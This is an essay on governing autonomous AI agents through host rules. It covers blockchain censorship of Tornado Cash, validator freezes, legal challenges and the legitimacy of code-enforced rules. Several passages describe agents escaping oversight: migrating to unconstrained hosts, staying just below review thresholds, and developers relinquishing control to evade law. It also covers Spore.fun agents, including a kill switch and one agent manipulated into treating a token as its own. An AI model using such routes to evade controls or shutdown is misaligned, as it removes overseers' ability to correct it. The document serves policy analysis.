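On Ethereum, specialists called builders usually assemble transactions into blocks. The validator whose turn it is, known as the proposer, chooses one of these blocks to add to the ledger. Either can avoid a transaction without breaking Ethereum's rules.

Brownworth and colleagues followed 12 large builders that produced about 79% of blocks. For the first year after the sanctions, the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions generally rose. A trial court upheld the sanctions on 17 August 2023, and by the end of that month, builders accounting for 89% of blocks had begun to leave these transactions out. Among the builders in the study, Titan Builder then handled nearly all Tornado Cash transactions. It had produced 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since February 2023.

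Even so, refusal on this scale only slows a transaction. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if a fraction s of blocks is open to a transaction, its average wait is about 12/s seconds. That is just under two minutes when s is 10.6%, and would be 20 minutes if s were 1%. Builders can stop the transaction completely only if all of them refuse it, and anyone may become a builder.

Proposers were less responsive to the courts. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post by two of the staff report's authors, finds that the two largest proposers, which together had about 40% of blocks, continued to accept blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions. Others avoided such blocks throughout the period. Blocks with these transactions paid 15% to 23% less in fees, so money doesn't explain the difference. The post concludes that some large proposers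 value resistance to censorship for its own sake.

These findings contradict Hu and Rong's claim in *Sovereign Agents* that a validator who refused particular transactions would violate the protocol and suffer financially. Some validators avoided Tornado Cash transactions without giving up any extra fees. Brownworth and colleagues saw no validators attempt the tougher measure of rejecting any block that contained such a transaction, even if someone else had proposed the block.

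Ethereum's developers are working on ways to make refusal less effective. Under one proposal, EIP-7805, 16 randomly chosen validators would each list pending transactions, and other validators would vote against a block that left out a listed transaction when there was room for it. If 90% of validators refused to list an agent's transactions, the chance that at least one of the 16 would list them would still be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The change would make it harder for block producers to exclude an agent informally, but it would not weaken a rule written into a smart contract or into Ethereum's definition of a valid transaction.

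### The courts and the end of the sanctions

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the cryptocurrency mixer. They lost in the trial court but won on appeal on 26 November 2024, when the appeals court held that immutable smart contracts are not "property" under the sanctions law (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The Treasury had compared the contracts to vending machines, and the trial court had accepted the analogy. The appeals court said that a vending machine has an owner and these contracts do not (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025).

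The ruling concerned only contracts that nobody can change. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that Tornado Cash also had contracts that could still be changed, but the users had not based their case on those. An agent's developer could see this as a reason to give up control of the program, since doing so may put it beyond the reach of this particular law.

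The U.S. Department of the Treasury did not appeal. On 21 March 2025 it removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list and told the court, in its *Notice* (2025), that the case was now moot. Venable notes that the Treasury presented the removal as its own choice, citing "novel legal and policy issues". Cristodaro and colleagues found little sign of recovery, though their data end only three months after the removal. Pressure on the services around a program can apparently still have effects after the legal order behind it has ended.

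### When validators freeze or reverse payments

If enough validators agree, they can change a blockchain's rules to stop a contract, as well as leave transactions out. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum, and diverted about 3.6 million ether. Hu and Fangting recall that stopping the contract took a contested hard fork, a rule change that splits the blockchain if some participants reject it. Most of the network adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The rest kept the old rules on what became Ethereum Classic, where the reversal never happened.

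Validators on Sui, a newer blockchain, acted much faster in May 2025. After a thief took more than $200 million from the exchange Cetus, they refused transactions from the thief's addresses, which froze about $160 million. They then approved a software change that allowed the money to be recovered without the thief's signature.

The design of the two blockchains explains part of the difference. On Sui, a transaction needs the approval of validators with at least two-thirds of the voting power, so a group with slightly more than a third can block it. On Ethereum, one willing proposer can include a transaction that most others would leave out, unless the others reject the whole block. A host rule that depends on validators' cooperation is therefore easier to enforce on Sui, though validator operators would still have to identify the agent's address.

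Neither intervention removed the option of moving to another host. The 2016 fork created a second host, with the old rules and its own copy of every contract. On Sui, the thief had moved some of the money to Ethereum before the freeze.

### Whether reaching a few hosts is enough

Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents can move to more permissive blockchains, but think this is easier to deal with than anonymous operators, because the hosts have few builders, who can be identified. Qu and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that control by clouds, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across several providers and countries and pay its own costs.

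The evidence from Tornado Cash fits both views. A few builders mattered a great deal, since their change of policy affected 89% of blocks, and use fell by about 72%. Yet the contracts kept working, and one builder with about a tenth of the blocks was enough to keep transactions moving. Hu and Rong's case is weaker for computing power, because anyone with a suitable machine can become a host. There are few chip makers, but they can't easily change machines they have already sold.

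How much the remaining agents matter depends on the harm. If each agent sends the same amount of spam, removing 72% of the agents removes 72% of the spam. The chance of a rare disaster falls by a smaller proportion. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With only 280 agents left, it is about 24%.

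That calculation assumes the remaining agents are no more dangerous than the ones that disappeared. Migration makes this doubtful, because agents whose business depends on breaking the rules have the most to gain from an unconstrained host. If the 280 were each 3.5 times as dangerous as the original average, the chance of a disaster would still be about 63%. The agents that disappeared would have accounted for almost none of the risk, so the constraint would have done almost nothing to prevent this kind of harm. It would work much better if the dangerous agents needed models, customers or payment services that only constrained hosts provide.

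## Who writes the constraints, and by what authority

Even on a host that agents can't do without, someone has to set the rules. Hu and Rong call the people and organisations who do this substrate-builders. They warn that these builders are often less accountable to the public than the regulators they would displace, and that the technical detail of their decisions hides how political those decisions are.

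### Who can change a host's rules

| Who | What they can change | How fast | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Which firmware counts as up to date, and what an attestation report can prove | Soon after verifiers fetch new reference values; years if the hardware itself is at fault | Governments; verifiers that keep their own list of acceptable machines |
| Cloud providers | Whether a machine runs, how much it may use and where it may connect | Almost at once | Courts and regulators; a customer can only complain or leave |
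| Blockchain developers and validators | Which transactions are valid and what they cost | About a year for Ethereum's cap on gas per transaction; much faster for refusing an address | Users and validators who keep the old software |
| Wallet and payment providers | Which payments they sign or pass on | From the next payment | Courts and regulators; sometimes the customer |
| Standards bodies | The formats and checks that hosts agree on | Often years | Any host that ignores the standard |

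An action usually needs the cooperation of several of these parties. Suppose an agent runs in a TEE on a rented cloud machine and pays through a signing service. The cloud provider can stop a payment by switching off the machine, and the signing service can stop it by refusing to sign. Neither can force the other to allow the payment. Adding a constraint is therefore easier than removing one, and a single cautious provider can block an agent that the law permits.

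Private companies enforcing their own terms of service can act fastest. Blockchain communities act more slowly and more publicly, but a government has nobody in particular to instruct. In *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers discuss a workaround they call regulation via governance. The law would impose duties on a network's operators and also put pressure on the social norms by which its community makes decisions.

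### Rules that define an action

Hu and Rong base their case for host rules on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern something people could do anyway, as table manners govern eating, while constitutive rules create the activity, as the rules of chess do. Someone who slides a rook diagonally hasn't made a chess move. Similarly, an Ethereum transfer with an invalid signature isn't penalized, because it never takes place.

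A constitutive rule has to exist before the agent acts, so its designers must foresee harms that a regulator could have waited to observe. Hu and Rong connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects.

The comparison with chess suits signatures better than limits. Suppose a host refuses agent B's order for €60 because B's limit is €40. The supplier would still have recognised it as an order, and a host with a higher limit would have paid it. The limit is an ordinary prohibition that is enforced very reliably. Calling it a definition makes it look less like a decision about what B may do, which someone needs the authority to make.

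Hu and Rong consider authority the central problem. Elected institutions back a building code that requires fire exits, but a rule that a few developers add to a blockchain holds just as firmly even if nobody authorised them to make it. Hu and Rong add that a rule may still be enforced after whoever issued it is gone.

### Four conditions for using this power

Hu and Rong set four conditions that host rules must meet to be defensible as well as effective. The first is *legitimacy*, which means that the rule-makers' power must have an acceptable source. One possible source is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), where holders of a project's tokens vote on its rules. They list its known weaknesses: wealthy holders dominate, few people vote, and people without tokens have no say. If holders of 20% of the tokens vote, someone with just over 10% can decide the result alone. The people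 an agent might defraud probably hold no tokens, so they would have no vote on the rules.

*Contestability* means that people can challenge, revise and override a rule through a fair procedure. *Transparency* requires the designers to publish the source code and explain in plain language which values and compromises it contains.

*Non-domination*, a concept from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, requires that nobody can use control of the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others. The sample code for the ERC-8183 escrow contract fails this test because its administrator has power over fees. The provider depends on the administrator's goodwill even if the administrator never misuses that power.

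These conditions can conflict. To correct a bad rule, someone needs the power to change the code, and that person could also abuse that power. Hu and Rong concede that no existing proposal fully solves the problem.

*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF, is an example of a technical design that leaves the question of authority open. It arranges authority in a hierarchy, with a national government at the top, then a state, a company, a user and an agent. As in a chain of signed permissions, each level can only tighten the rules it inherits. A holder of authority can suspend an agent, end its session or halt it immediately, and can do the same to every agent below it in the hierarchy.

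In Howlett's protocol, one key at the top authorises all the others, and each jurisdiction decides who holds it. A strict order of precedence is itself a political choice, although Howlett calls the protocol "values-neutral". An agent that buys in one country and sells in another could fall under two governments with incompatible rules. The protocol allows several hierarchies at once and evaluates them in a declared order, so someone has to decide which government comes first.

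### Exceptions and appeals

Legal scholars had criticised the enforcement of rules through software before anyone proposed it for agents. Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that such enforcement merges three tasks that constitutional democracies keep apart. Normally a parliament enacts a law, an official applies it, and a court can decide that the official misunderstood it. A programmer who turns the law into code settles its interpretation and application before anyone knows what cases will arise.

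Courts use deliberately open terms such as "reasonable" and "good faith" to handle unforeseen cases. Programmers must remove that openness, because a computer needs a definite condition to test. They can keep adding sub-rules for special cases, but Hildebrandt expects these always to lag behind events. She sees the openness of legal language as a strength, because it lets people challenge an interpretation without abandoning the law.

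Suppose a pharmacy's purchasing agent has a limit of €100 a day, and one evening it needs to pay €130 for an urgent delivery of insulin. A human buyer might exceed the limit and explain the next morning, but the host blocks the payment. Its programmers could add an exception for emergencies, but the host can't verify that one exists. If the exception relies on the agent's report, any agent misled by hostile text can use it too.

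The usual response is to let a person review refusals. This makes the rule fairer but less reliable. Suppose a host handles 10,000 payment requests a day and wrongly refuses 100. If all 100 are appealed, along with 50 correct refusals, reviewing them at ten minutes each takes 25 hours of work a day. If the reviewers mistakenly overturn 4% of the correct refusals, they allow two forbidden payments a day that the rule alone would have stopped. Attackers would also learn which stories persuade the reviewers.

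Compensation would preserve more of the rule's reliability, because the host could keep refusing every payment above the limit while a fund paid people who lost money through a wrongful refusal. But compensation the next day would come too late for someone who needed to buy insulin that evening.

In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) propose a global registry that sorts agents into four levels of risk, a system for resolving disputes without a central authority, and compulsory insurance to cover the harm that agents do. They also propose a complete ban on agents that pose severe threats to rights and safety. Judging whether an agent belongs in that group would require the kind of open-ended interpretation that Hildebrandt thinks code can't provide.

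Hildebrandt's minimum requirement is a right to appeal against an automated decision, get a meaningful explanation and a legal justification for it, and take the matter to an independent court. She stresses that explaining the software does not justify the decision. The fact that 130 is more than 100 explains why the host refused the pharmacy, but someone still has to justify the limit of 100. Hildebrandt also worries that many appeals would make such systems expensive, and that legislatures would respond by restricting the right to appeal.

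In *Regulation by blockchain*, Yeung (2019) distinguishes several relations between blockchain code and ordinary law. In one of them, people use a blockchain to coordinate their dealings without the delays and costs of the legal process. A review of her article on the legal site Jotwell points out that they give up the protections for property, dignity and physical safety that ordinary law applies to every transaction and that the code does not guarantee.

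A host's refusal can harm people who never dealt with the host, such as the pharmacy's patients. A defender of host rules could argue that an agent has no dignity and no right to a hearing, which is a good answer when the host stops an ownerless agent from sending spam but doesn't address the harm to those patients. An ownerless agent also has nobody to appeal for it, so a wrongful refusal might go uncorrected even if the agent's customers lost money.

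### Choices hidden in the code

Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, argues that a law requiring safeguards in software gives the software's designers the power to make rules. He takes his main example from the draft EU AI Act, which required high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. One designer might build the most accurate system possible, while another might accept lower accuracy for a system whose decisions people can understand. Both systems could comply, but they would affect people differently.

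A requirement that agents identify themselves also leaves designers to decide what counts as identification. ERC-8004 lets an agent's owner remain anonymous, while other designers might require a passport. The choice affects privacy, access and the chance of compensating victims, but it could appear in the code only as a check on the format of one field.

Some scholars argue that software prevents officials from enforcing rules arbitrarily. Almada answers that it replaces arbitrary decisions by officials with arbitrary decisions by designers, who don't have to follow the procedures that make legislatures representative.

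Designers could reduce this problem by publishing their choices and consulting the people affected. But consultation is difficult because, as Hu and colleagues observe, protocols are too abstract for most people to comment on. Publication also makes some rules easier to evade. For example, an agent that knows the threshold for review can stay just below it. Other rules, such as requiring a valid signature for every payment, work just as well when everyone knows them. Hosts can therefore publish such rules in full, but they may want to keep their fraud-check thresholds private, and then outsiders can't judge whether those thresholds are fair.

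Almada criticises the approach but accepts, in an article on machine learning, that design requirements can work for well-defined problems that software can express clearly. His criticism therefore applies least to limits on gas or spending and most to filters that try to recognise deception.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

Software can also keep enforcing a rule after the law or public opinion has changed. Unlike an old statute, which a judge can read in a new way, old code applies its designer's interpretation until someone changes it. Almada points out that businesses and governments still rely on systems from the 1970s or earlier, and that the people who understood such systems may have retired or died.

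His remedies include building systems from modules that engineers can replace separately, preserving knowledge of old technology, and recalling systems whose risks are unacceptable. These suit a cloud provider, which can update or withdraw its own software. Nobody can recall a smart contract whose developers kept no control over it. Hu and Rong suggest upgrade procedures, forks and expiry dates for blockchains, but each of these makes the constraint less dependable.

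| Remedy | What it corrects | Cost in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade by a small group | Errors and outdated rules, quickly | Whoever steals or buys enough of the group's keys can remove the constraint |
| Upgrade after a waiting period | The same, with time for users to object or leave | An attacker can exploit a known flaw until the wait ends |
| Fork | A rule that a large minority rejects | Agents can use the version without the constraint |
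| Expiry date | Rules that nobody would adopt again | Either the constraint lapses or the host stops working if nobody renews it |

The designers have to decide in advance what happens when a spending limit reaches its expiry date. If the limit lapses, an agent or attacker can wait for that day. If the host refuses all payments until someone renews the limit, one missed vote halts every honest agent. A compromise would keep the old limit in force for a short period while the host warned its users, but a minority that liked the old limit could prolong it by delaying the vote.

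### What builders of decentralised agents say

People who build these agents already have to choose between a rule nobody can change and a way to intervene. Hu and colleagues held 13 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with developers, founders, researchers and others with experience of deploying decentralised agents. They recruited participants by emailing known developers and asking the first participants for referrals. They also analysed ten recordings of public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit. One researcher drew up a set of themes from three transcripts, discussed it with colleagues and then applied it to the rest.

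The sample is small, and most of the participants earn their living in the field. The interviews can show what some builders think and do, but not how common their views are. The sample also leaves out regulators and people whom agents have harmed.

The main motive participants gave was distrust of people. One said that buyers trust an agent's token because the agent holds the keys, so no human can suddenly sell everything. These builders see an off switch as a defect because whoever controls it could abuse it. Hu and colleagues also conclude that an off switch keeps humans in central control, which decentralised agents are meant to avoid.

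Yet several participants had built or wanted a way to intervene. One developer said his team had added a kill switch to Spore.fun, so that the server stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. This qualifies Hu and Rong's later claim that even the deployers can't stop Spore.fun's agents. The deployers may be unable to stop a particular agent at will, but they wrote a rule that stops some of them. The rule is based on price rather than harm, so an agent that made money by defrauding people would keep running.

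Others suggested human "counselors" who could veto unusual actions, or a group that jointly approves upgrades and can freeze an agent. Three participants said people could stop an agent by withdrawing support such as access to outside services. One of them thought most current agents would fail without their data feeds. Another participant doubted that anyone could prove a shutdown was final, because it is hard to show that the agent will not start again elsewhere.

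Participants also described problems they couldn't easily fix. On one social app, agents posted content that broke the community's norms and nobody could delete. On Spore.fun, people filled an agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent treated the token as its own. One developer accepted that his team was legally responsible for an agent's conduct because the team kept the agent running, even though someone else had launched its coin. Hu and colleagues found that builders had not fully anticipated many of these difficulties before deployment. That is a reason to doubt that the designers of a permanent host rule would foresee everything it needs.

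### What the law requires now

According to Jotwell's review, Yeung expects states to pursue individual cases, rather than regulate broadly, when blockchain systems are meant to evade the law. Several laws that already affect agents mainly serve other purposes.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically. Their providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that buys office paper would probably not count as high-risk. Hu and Rong write that the Act's exemptions for open-source models assume an identifiable provider and don't mention pseudonymous developers or agents that pay for themselves.

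The Act also requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This disclosure doesn't identify the agent or who runs it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect the people whose data a system processes. If a host refused such a person a service, the regulation could require some of the safeguards Hildebrandt wants.

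Rules on identifying customers go furthest in finance. EU anti-money-laundering law requires cryptocurrency exchanges, and wallet providers that hold their customers' keys, to identify their customers. An agent that holds its own key doesn't need such a provider. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Trump has since revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal.

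| Measure | Status | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging | Binding law, postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, notice that a system is AI | Binding law | Providers of systems that deal with people |
| EU data protection law, automated decisions | Binding law | Whoever makes the decision about a person |
| EU money-laundering law, customer identity | Binding law | Exchanges and wallet providers that hold keys |
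| US identity checks for foreign cloud customers | Proposed in 2024 | American cloud providers |
| Chaffer and colleagues' registry | Academic proposal | Whoever chose to join |
| IETF working group's draft on agent identity | Draft of a voluntary standard | Hosts that adopted it |
| Howlett's protocol | Individual draft, expires on 10 December 2026 | Hosts and agents that chose to join |

The binding measures in the table cover parts of what the three constraints would do, but none requires a host to refuse an agent that has no identifiable owner. The drafts that come closest to such a rule are voluntary. Howlett relies instead on commercial pressure, since businesses that joined the scheme would refuse to deal with agents that had no valid badge. This would work only if enough businesses joined, and they could then exclude an agent from much of the market before any legislature had decided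 that they should have that power.
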